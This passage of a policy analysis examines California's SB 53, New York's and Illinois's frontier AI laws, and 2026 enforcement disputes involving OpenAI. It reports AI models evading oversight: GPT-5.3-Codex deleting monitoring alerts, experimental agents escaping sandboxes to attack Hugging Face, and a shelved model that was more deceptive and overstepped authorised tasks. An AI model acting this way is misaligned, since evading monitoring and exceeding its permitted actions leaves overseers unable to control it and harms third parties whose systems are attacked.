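SB 1047 dealt with "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and would have imposed a form of liability on developers, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms. They would also have had to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers.

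Under a standard of care, a court decides how much care was enough, and a company's own policy is only part of the evidence. If a developer released a model after its tests showed that the model gave beginners useful help with a dangerous pathogen, a court could have asked under SB 1047 whether a reasonable developer would have done the same. Under SB 53, the main question would be whether the company's own framework ruled out the release.

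In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted binding rules in principle, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" and that California might have to act without Congress. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

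The complaint about size in SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which likewise covers only models above a computation threshold. The complaint about strict standards does not apply, because SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own for any use of a model. The difference in what the two bills required of developers therefore mattered more than the difference in which developers they covered. Many Silicon Valley companies, including OpenAI, had opposed SB 1047.

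### The expert report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to advise the state. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June 2025. According to a summary by the lawyer Jason Loring, it favoured a "trust but verify" approach, with greater transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and legal thresholds that could change with the technology. The report's principles also included whistleblower protection, according to MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025).

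The case for transparency starts from the fact that developers study the dangers of their models internally, while officials and the public see little of the results. If developers have to publish their practices, lawmakers gain evidence for later rules, and outsiders can compare companies' safeguards. California's legislators endorsed the experts' principles in SB 53's opening findings, arguing that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust".

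This argument is strongest when nobody yet knows which safety measures work. It gives less reason to expect that publication will prevent harm, because a company can honestly describe inadequate safeguards. State senator Jerry McNerney said in a California State Senate press release that independent third-party evaluation was also one of the experts' primary recommendations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the experts' report, but California did not legislate for independent evaluation until 2026, and then only as a voluntary scheme.

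### The duty to write and follow a framework

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Lawmakers, not developers, wrote the statute, but they built it around documents that developers already had. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credits the major developers with making safety frameworks "an industry best practice" in its findings, but adds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

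The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold or begun a training run intended to pass it, so a developer can have legal duties before its model is finished. Only large developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold, need a framework.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The duty to comply matters because companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, but nobody could fine them for ignoring them. California's Attorney General can now ask a court to fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

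The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company;
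5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

Companies' voluntary frameworks already covered many of these topics. The statute also resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy in how it measures danger. Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people could find it in similar form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model.

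SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, which matters because a company may run its most capable models for months before releasing them. The European Commission may lack authority over that period, as the dispute about OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing accidents shows.

However, the law requires developers only to describe their approach. An earlier draft would have made them describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to a summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but lawmakers removed that phrase. A developer that promises to consult outside experts where appropriate has arguably described its approach to using third parties, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove that it had broken the promise.

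Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, apparently counted from when they make the change. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new version and explain the change almost a month later.

### What developers must publish and report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report mostly covers basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in the "system card" that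 developers commonly publish with a new model.

Developers may remove trade secrets from these documents, and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally state what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. So the public sees more than it does under the EU's Code of Practice, but California officials receive much less than the EU's AI Office does.

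Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. A developer that carries out fewer assessments will have less to send, unless its framework commits it to more.

Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

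- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

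These definitions omit some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to injury or another listed harm. If a model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the incident, as long as the model had not deceived the developer. Only the deception clause applies before harm occurs, so it gives the state its best chance of an early warning.

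The public will learn little about individual incidents because California's public records law does not apply to the reports. The Office of Emergency Services will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting on 1 January 2027.

Under SB 53, the office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident reporting rules if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer must declare that it intends to use this option, and it then breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Federal guidance that was only advisory could therefore become binding. The option covers only incident reports, so the developer would still need a safety framework. The entire law also does not apply wherever federal law preempts it, and some in Washington have pursued such preemption.

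### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees are likely to know about a breach before officials do, so much of the law's enforcement depends on them. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing an employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the allegation.

The whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem while doing unrelated work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not to journalists.

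The law gives fairly strong protection to the staff it covers. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can award legal fees to employees who win. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

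A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's 3%, though several violations could raise the total.

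SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for failing to do so, because its penalty clause doesn't cover them. This may matter for a well-funded start-up, which could train a very capable model long before it earns $500 million a year.

### Five Seoul promises in SB 53

The table compares five of the promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 with the matching parts of SB 53.

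| Seoul promise | SB 53 requirement for large developers | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company chose them | Describe how the company defines and assesses capability thresholds | Kept, but the company need not state how much risk is intolerable |
| Do not develop or deploy a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use | Dropped as a general rule |
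| Publish a framework and explain how the company carries it out | Publish a framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Kept, with a fine and a fixed time for each report |
| Explain how, if at all, governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks | Describe the use of third parties, and state the extent of their involvement for each model | Narrowed to third-party assessors, with added detail on each model |
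| Explain changes of approach publicly | Publish each material change and a justification within 30 days | Kept, with a deadline |

The most important voluntary commitment that California's law does not itself require is the promise to stop. The law binds a company to that promise only if the company wrote it into its own framework, and only six of the twelve frameworks that METR compared included it in full. The law is therefore strictest with the companies that promised most, and a company that left the promise out in 2025 has little legal reason to add it now.

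Lawmakers also added protections that the Seoul text lacked, including deadlines for reporting incidents and rules on whistleblowers. SB 53 applies to any developer that meets its thresholds, including companies that never signed the Seoul commitments.

### New York creates a regulator

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York initially chose a stricter approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, according to the lawyer Alexander Touma. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces the text first enacted, which barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". As under SB 1047, a company could have broken the law even if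 it followed its own policy.

The first text also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. State officials could ask for a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

The March 2026 amendment repealed all of this before the state could show how it would work. The replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies SB 53's definitions and its ten framework topics almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It omits SB 53's whistleblower protections but goes further than California's law in other respects.

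Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The first version of the act already included this deadline. If a model is still spreading or its weights have just been stolen, a state can do more with a report after three days than after two weeks, though early reports will probably contain more mistakes.

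The amendment also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The office's most important power is to write rules. It can consider requiring further reports or publications, including having developers submit their frameworks to the office and provide more information after an incident. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, and the office could presumably define how much detail is enough. The act does not explicitly let the office reject a framework for being too lenient, but the office is still closer to Braithwaite's agency than anything in SB 53.

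Large developers will pay for the office. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, they can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company's contacts and major owners. A company that fails to file it, or to correct false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A large developer that violates its framework or the act's other main duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

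### Illinois requires an outside audit

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. He said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, and a common state model is emerging.

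Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, will check whether a large developer has complied with the act and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

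The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed form (the version lawmakers approved before final passage), contains rules meant to keep auditors independent. It would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors would see unredacted documents, although a developer could require them to read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, who may hope for more work the following year. The bill does not provide for the government inspectors Braithwaite proposed to check how tough auditors are.

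A more basic limitation is that the audit tests whether a developer has followed its framework and the act's other rules, not whether the framework is strict enough. The auditor can recommend better policies, but a developer with very high thresholds could in principle receive a clean report. The audit would still be valuable because it could reveal that a developer had skipped tests or ignored their results.

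| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

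Under the engrossed text of the Illinois act, a developer can comply by following federal standards only if those standards require equivalent independent audits. Congress could still preempt the act.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, but companies can choose whether to use them. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law.

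California has therefore begun to regulate auditors, although SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire them. Another California law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to obtain independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The same review lists Connecticut and Virginia as having state-recognised frameworks for AI auditing. Of the three states with frontier safety laws, only Illinois requires an annual audit of the developer.

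### No minimum standard and no routine checks

Critics of SB 53 object that it sets no minimum level of safety and provides for no routine verification. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and removed safety and liability provisions. The bill's history supports part of this account. An earlier draft would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General, but lawmakers deleted the requirement.

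SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a developer can comply fully while setting thresholds so high that no model will reach them. Its closest equivalent to SB 1047's duty is a finding that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the finding does not require them to do so. SB 53 does leave other laws intact, including negligence law.

Without verification, the existing duties are harder to enforce. The Attorney General can compare a company's public documents with one another, but will often need a whistleblower or an incident to learn that the company skipped a test. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Illinois's audits with California's reliance on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance.

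Defenders reply that the science is too young for detailed rules. Newsom argued in his veto message that ways of managing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving" and that regulation had to keep pace. The evidence on company frameworks partly supports this argument, since even the twelve companies' best practices combined scored poorly on risk analysis. If lawmakers had fixed particular tests in 2025, developers might now be running tests that no longer reveal much. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) also points to the annual recommendations for updating the law, although the statute limits these to definitions of who and what it covers.

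This is a good reason not to write numerical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker argument against a standard of reasonable care, which adapts by itself because a court considers what a careful developer would have known at the time. But under that standard, developers can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a court, and judges with little technical training would have to decide. A legislature could reasonably prefer a clear duty to a flexible one, though much of the language in companies' frameworks is also unclear.

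Scientific uncertainty is an even weaker reason for the lack of checks. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the best ones. The practical difficulty is a shortage of qualified auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, also opposed California's 2026 auditing bills, arguing that national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. These concerns could justify delaying an audit requirement, as Illinois did and as the early draft of SB 53 would have done, but the final SB 53 doesn't require audits at all.

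## The first year of enforceable frameworks, 2026

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a dispute showed how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 5 February, treated the company's new coding model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a rating it had given no earlier release. Within days, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of ignoring safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

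### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The rule comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025). A model counts as High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit cyberattacks, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI promised several kinds of safeguard for such models. Some are meant to stop hackers from misusing the model. Others deal with misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging the company's research. OpenAI promised to have the misalignment safeguards in place "for large-scale internal deployment".

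GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one, the model had to break into simulated computer networks, and it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model warranted a High capability rating, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that level of capability.

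The Midas Project, which had earlier graded companies on their Seoul commitments, claimed that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's account partly supports this. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether the rule applied.

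OpenAI argued that the safeguards are needed only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

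The Midas Project has the better reading of what OpenAI wrote. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. The next column, which lists the safeguards, contains no condition about autonomy. Some safeguards there apply only to external deployment and others only to large-scale internal use, so OpenAI's drafters evidently knew how to limit a safeguard when they wanted to. OpenAI's reading makes sense as an account of why the rule exists, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape.

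OpenAI's case is also weaker than it looks, even on the company's own reading. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was able to automate whole cyberattacks, which is close to its definition of long-range autonomy. It had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The results were mixed. US government testers saw the model continue to make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. In one simulated network, it found a key to the monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. But it failed Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and the evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception. OpenAI assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability but required positive evidence of autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading.

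Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors usually decline to comment on possible investigations, but the office's silence left other developers without guidance on how the state would read an unclear framework.

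### Who decides what a company's rule means?

A court applying an ordinary statute tries to work out what the legislature meant. In SB 53, the legislature wrote only the duty to comply, and OpenAI wrote the rule it must follow. OpenAI's defence rests on what it intended, which outsiders can't check without internal drafts and emails. If the author's intention decided the case, a company would rarely lose.

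Existing legal principles offer some support to both sides. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer, and this would favour the Midas Project. But courts are also reluctant to impose a penalty under a rule that did not give fair warning. That would favour OpenAI, although the argument is weak when the company wrote the rule itself.

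US courts have also sometimes deferred to a federal agency's reading of its own unclear regulations. Critics objected that this rewarded agencies for writing vaguely, and the Supreme Court narrowed the practice in 2019. The objection is stronger against deferring to a company, which can avoid a fine by choosing a convenient reading. The contract principle seems the best fit for SB 53, since the developer alone chooses the words and can change them whenever it likes.

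SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework and explain the change up to 30 days later, so OpenAI could easily have corrected the sentence in its framework before releasing the model. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI said only that it had "recently realized" the problem.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake about what the framework means might excuse OpenAI's statement that it had complied. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. A developer that honestly misreads its framework could therefore still owe a penalty for violating it.

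In practice, the company's reading prevails unless the Attorney General sues, because the company's staff apply the rule every day. The agency in Braithwaite's model would have read the sentence before anyone relied on it and could have asked OpenAI which meaning it intended. In California, officials may have no reason to study such a sentence until someone alleges a breach.

### What changed in the frameworks

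Since May 2026, OpenAI's legal framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework, while the Preparedness Framework has remained a voluntary policy. The table compares the two.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
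| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| A model that can automate whole cyberattacks, used inside the company | Safeguards against misalignment that meet a named standard, for large-scale use | "Appropriate" safeguards, suited to the model and its use |
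| A model at the highest level for cyberattacks | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

The legal framework covers more dangers than the voluntary one, and much smaller disasters, largely because California and the EU required it to. But OpenAI's commitments in it are less specific. Both documents define the highest level for cyberattacks in almost the same way, but OpenAI commits to halting development only in the voluntary one. The legal framework says a model "may be approved" for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that a model with unacceptable risk would not be approved, but a prosecutor would find that harder to enforce than an explicit ban.

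The split would also change a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February OpenAI defended itself by explaining what the Preparedness Framework meant. It could now argue that SB 53 doesn't enforce that document. The argument might fail, because the law defines a framework by its content, but the state would have to defeat it before arguing about any particular sentence.

Anthropic had made the same split in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. The voluntary policies have also become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that four developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had diluted or dropped their commitments to stop development when a model approached certain danger levels (reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). In December 2025, METR had still found such commitments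 in all four companies' frameworks.

### Did enforceability make companies promise less?

If the state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less. The changes described above fit this explanation, but some of the loosening came too early for SB 53 to have caused it. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI replaced this with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which requires a judgement instead of a score.

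The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers OpenAI tracks and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient safeguards. To remain on the main list, a danger had to meet five criteria, including that its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion would probably fail that criterion because its effects build up slowly, which is a coherent reason for dropping it that is unrelated to fines.

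In August 2025, xAI also dropped the cyberattack thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, before any law could enforce them. Companies can evidently weaken their commitments because of competition, or because a model is about to exceed a threshold, even without regulation.

The Future of Life Institute's finding is harder to interpret because all four companies it names operate under the same new laws, so there is no comparable group of developers free of those laws. To blame enforceability, one would need to show that developers outside the reach of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act kept stronger promises. The record of the Seoul signatories suggests they did not, as several companies based outside the United States and the EU never published a framework.

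The best evidence for the claim is the decision to write two documents. OpenAI says it did so because its own policy uses different definitions and evolves with the science. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document. Enforceability seems to have affected where the companies put their strictest promises more than whether they made them. The placement matters a great deal to a regulator, who can most easily enforce the document the company has designated.

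### OpenAI slows down and shelves a model

Later in 2026 OpenAI applied some of its voluntary rules even though they put it at a real disadvantage. A few weeks after its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

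The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, that it had slowed the growth of its models and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs.

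It is unclear whether a two-week pause in one type of training amounts to a halt in development. The rule is also weaker than it appears, because OpenAI can end the halt as soon as it has specified the missing safeguards, and it decides what they should be. On the day it announced the pause, the company also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). There were good reasons for a rewrite, but the company was revising its strictest rule just as the rule began to apply, and no official had to approve the new version.

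A clearer case came at the end of September. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal testing (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

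This is good evidence that company standards can stop a release. A developer with strong competitors gave up a planned launch, and no regulator is known to have ordered it to. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works, because OpenAI's legal framework requires it to hold a model back only if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, and a more lenient judgement could have let the release go ahead. The law may still have had some influence. Once staff had recorded that a model failed the company's tests, releasing it would have created evidence for a lawsuit, which the Attorney General could have subpoenaed.

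OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and after July another serious incident would have been very damaging. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. It also describes safeguards for the research stage, including sandboxes and close monitoring of models inside the company. OpenAI was therefore adding promises in some areas while its critics complained of weaker ones in others.

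### The July attack and the gap in SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face tested SB 53 more severely than the February dispute had, and much of the law did not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily, after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

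KQED gives as a further reason that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is debatable, because the exclusion is in the clause on models that deceive their developers and covers tests designed to provoke that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. The state's conclusion is still defensible, because exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception.

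In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a company's internal security.

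This request suggests that companies do not always want weaker rules, though OpenAI had something to gain from it. A new duty would also bind competitors, and OpenAI was already paying for the monitoring. The company's proposed definition of a serious incident was also narrow, covering only conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It would exclude an agent that escaped onto the internet without threatening anyone's confidential data, as well as an attack confined to OpenAI's own systems.

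State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the attack that he still considered the law strong but thought more work remained. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill's duty to take reasonable care would have suited this case better because the duty did not depend on a list of reportable incidents. But SB 1047 also dealt with catastrophic harms, and it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, since the attack was far from catastrophic.

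### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. The suit relies on two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules.

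The fraud claim under the Unfair Competition Law depends on a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If the state proves this, OpenAI's voluntary safety statements will have created legal liability because they were misleading, even if no statute required them.

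The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies has a similar role. A large developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53 whether or not it misled anyone. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a broken policy instead helps to show that the company's assurances were false or its conduct unfair. The state can therefore use policies that OpenAI never designated as legal documents, but it has more to prove, since a company can break an internal policy without deceiving the public about it.

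A public nuisance claim does not depend on promises. The state has to show, roughly, that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with something the whole community shares, such as public safety, and can then ask a court to order it to stop. OpenAI could object that an attack on one company is a private harm. The state anticipates this in its complaint by alleging other attacks, including on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases with health information. It also argues that future incidents could put almost any system connected to the internet at risk. A court would have to decide whether this danger is specific enough to count as a nuisance, which is difficult when the risk arises inside a company's research programme.

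Neither the list of laws on the complaint's front page nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53, which suggests that the state is not suing for SB 53's own penalties. The state could still argue in principle that OpenAI broke SB 53 and therefore also competed unfairly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

Several reasons could explain the reliance on older laws. SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported, and the limited scope of OpenAI's framework would complicate a claim that the company broke it. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The company could argue that experimental agents in a test environment were neither. Because SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use,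 the state might reply that the framework itself was inadequate. That would be a harder case to make than one about misleading statements, because the statute only requires a developer to describe its approach.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not, such as the court order the state is seeking to make OpenAI change its practices. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments.

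The investigation shows how little SB 53 helps an official who wants information. The state used subpoenas, and complains that OpenAI answered them with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The European Commission can itself fine a company for misleading answers, but California's Attorney General may have to ask a court to enforce a subpoena. SB 53's incident reports would not have supplied the missing information, because the law did not require a report in this case.

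OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some factual support, as Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. But it is a limited defence. Other labs' failures might help show that OpenAI's testing was no worse than usual in the industry, which a court could consider in deciding whether its conduct was unreasonable, but they would not make a misleading statement true. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The improvements may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but the state can also argue that OpenAI could have made them before July.

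## Washington's new round of promises and bills, 2025 to 2026

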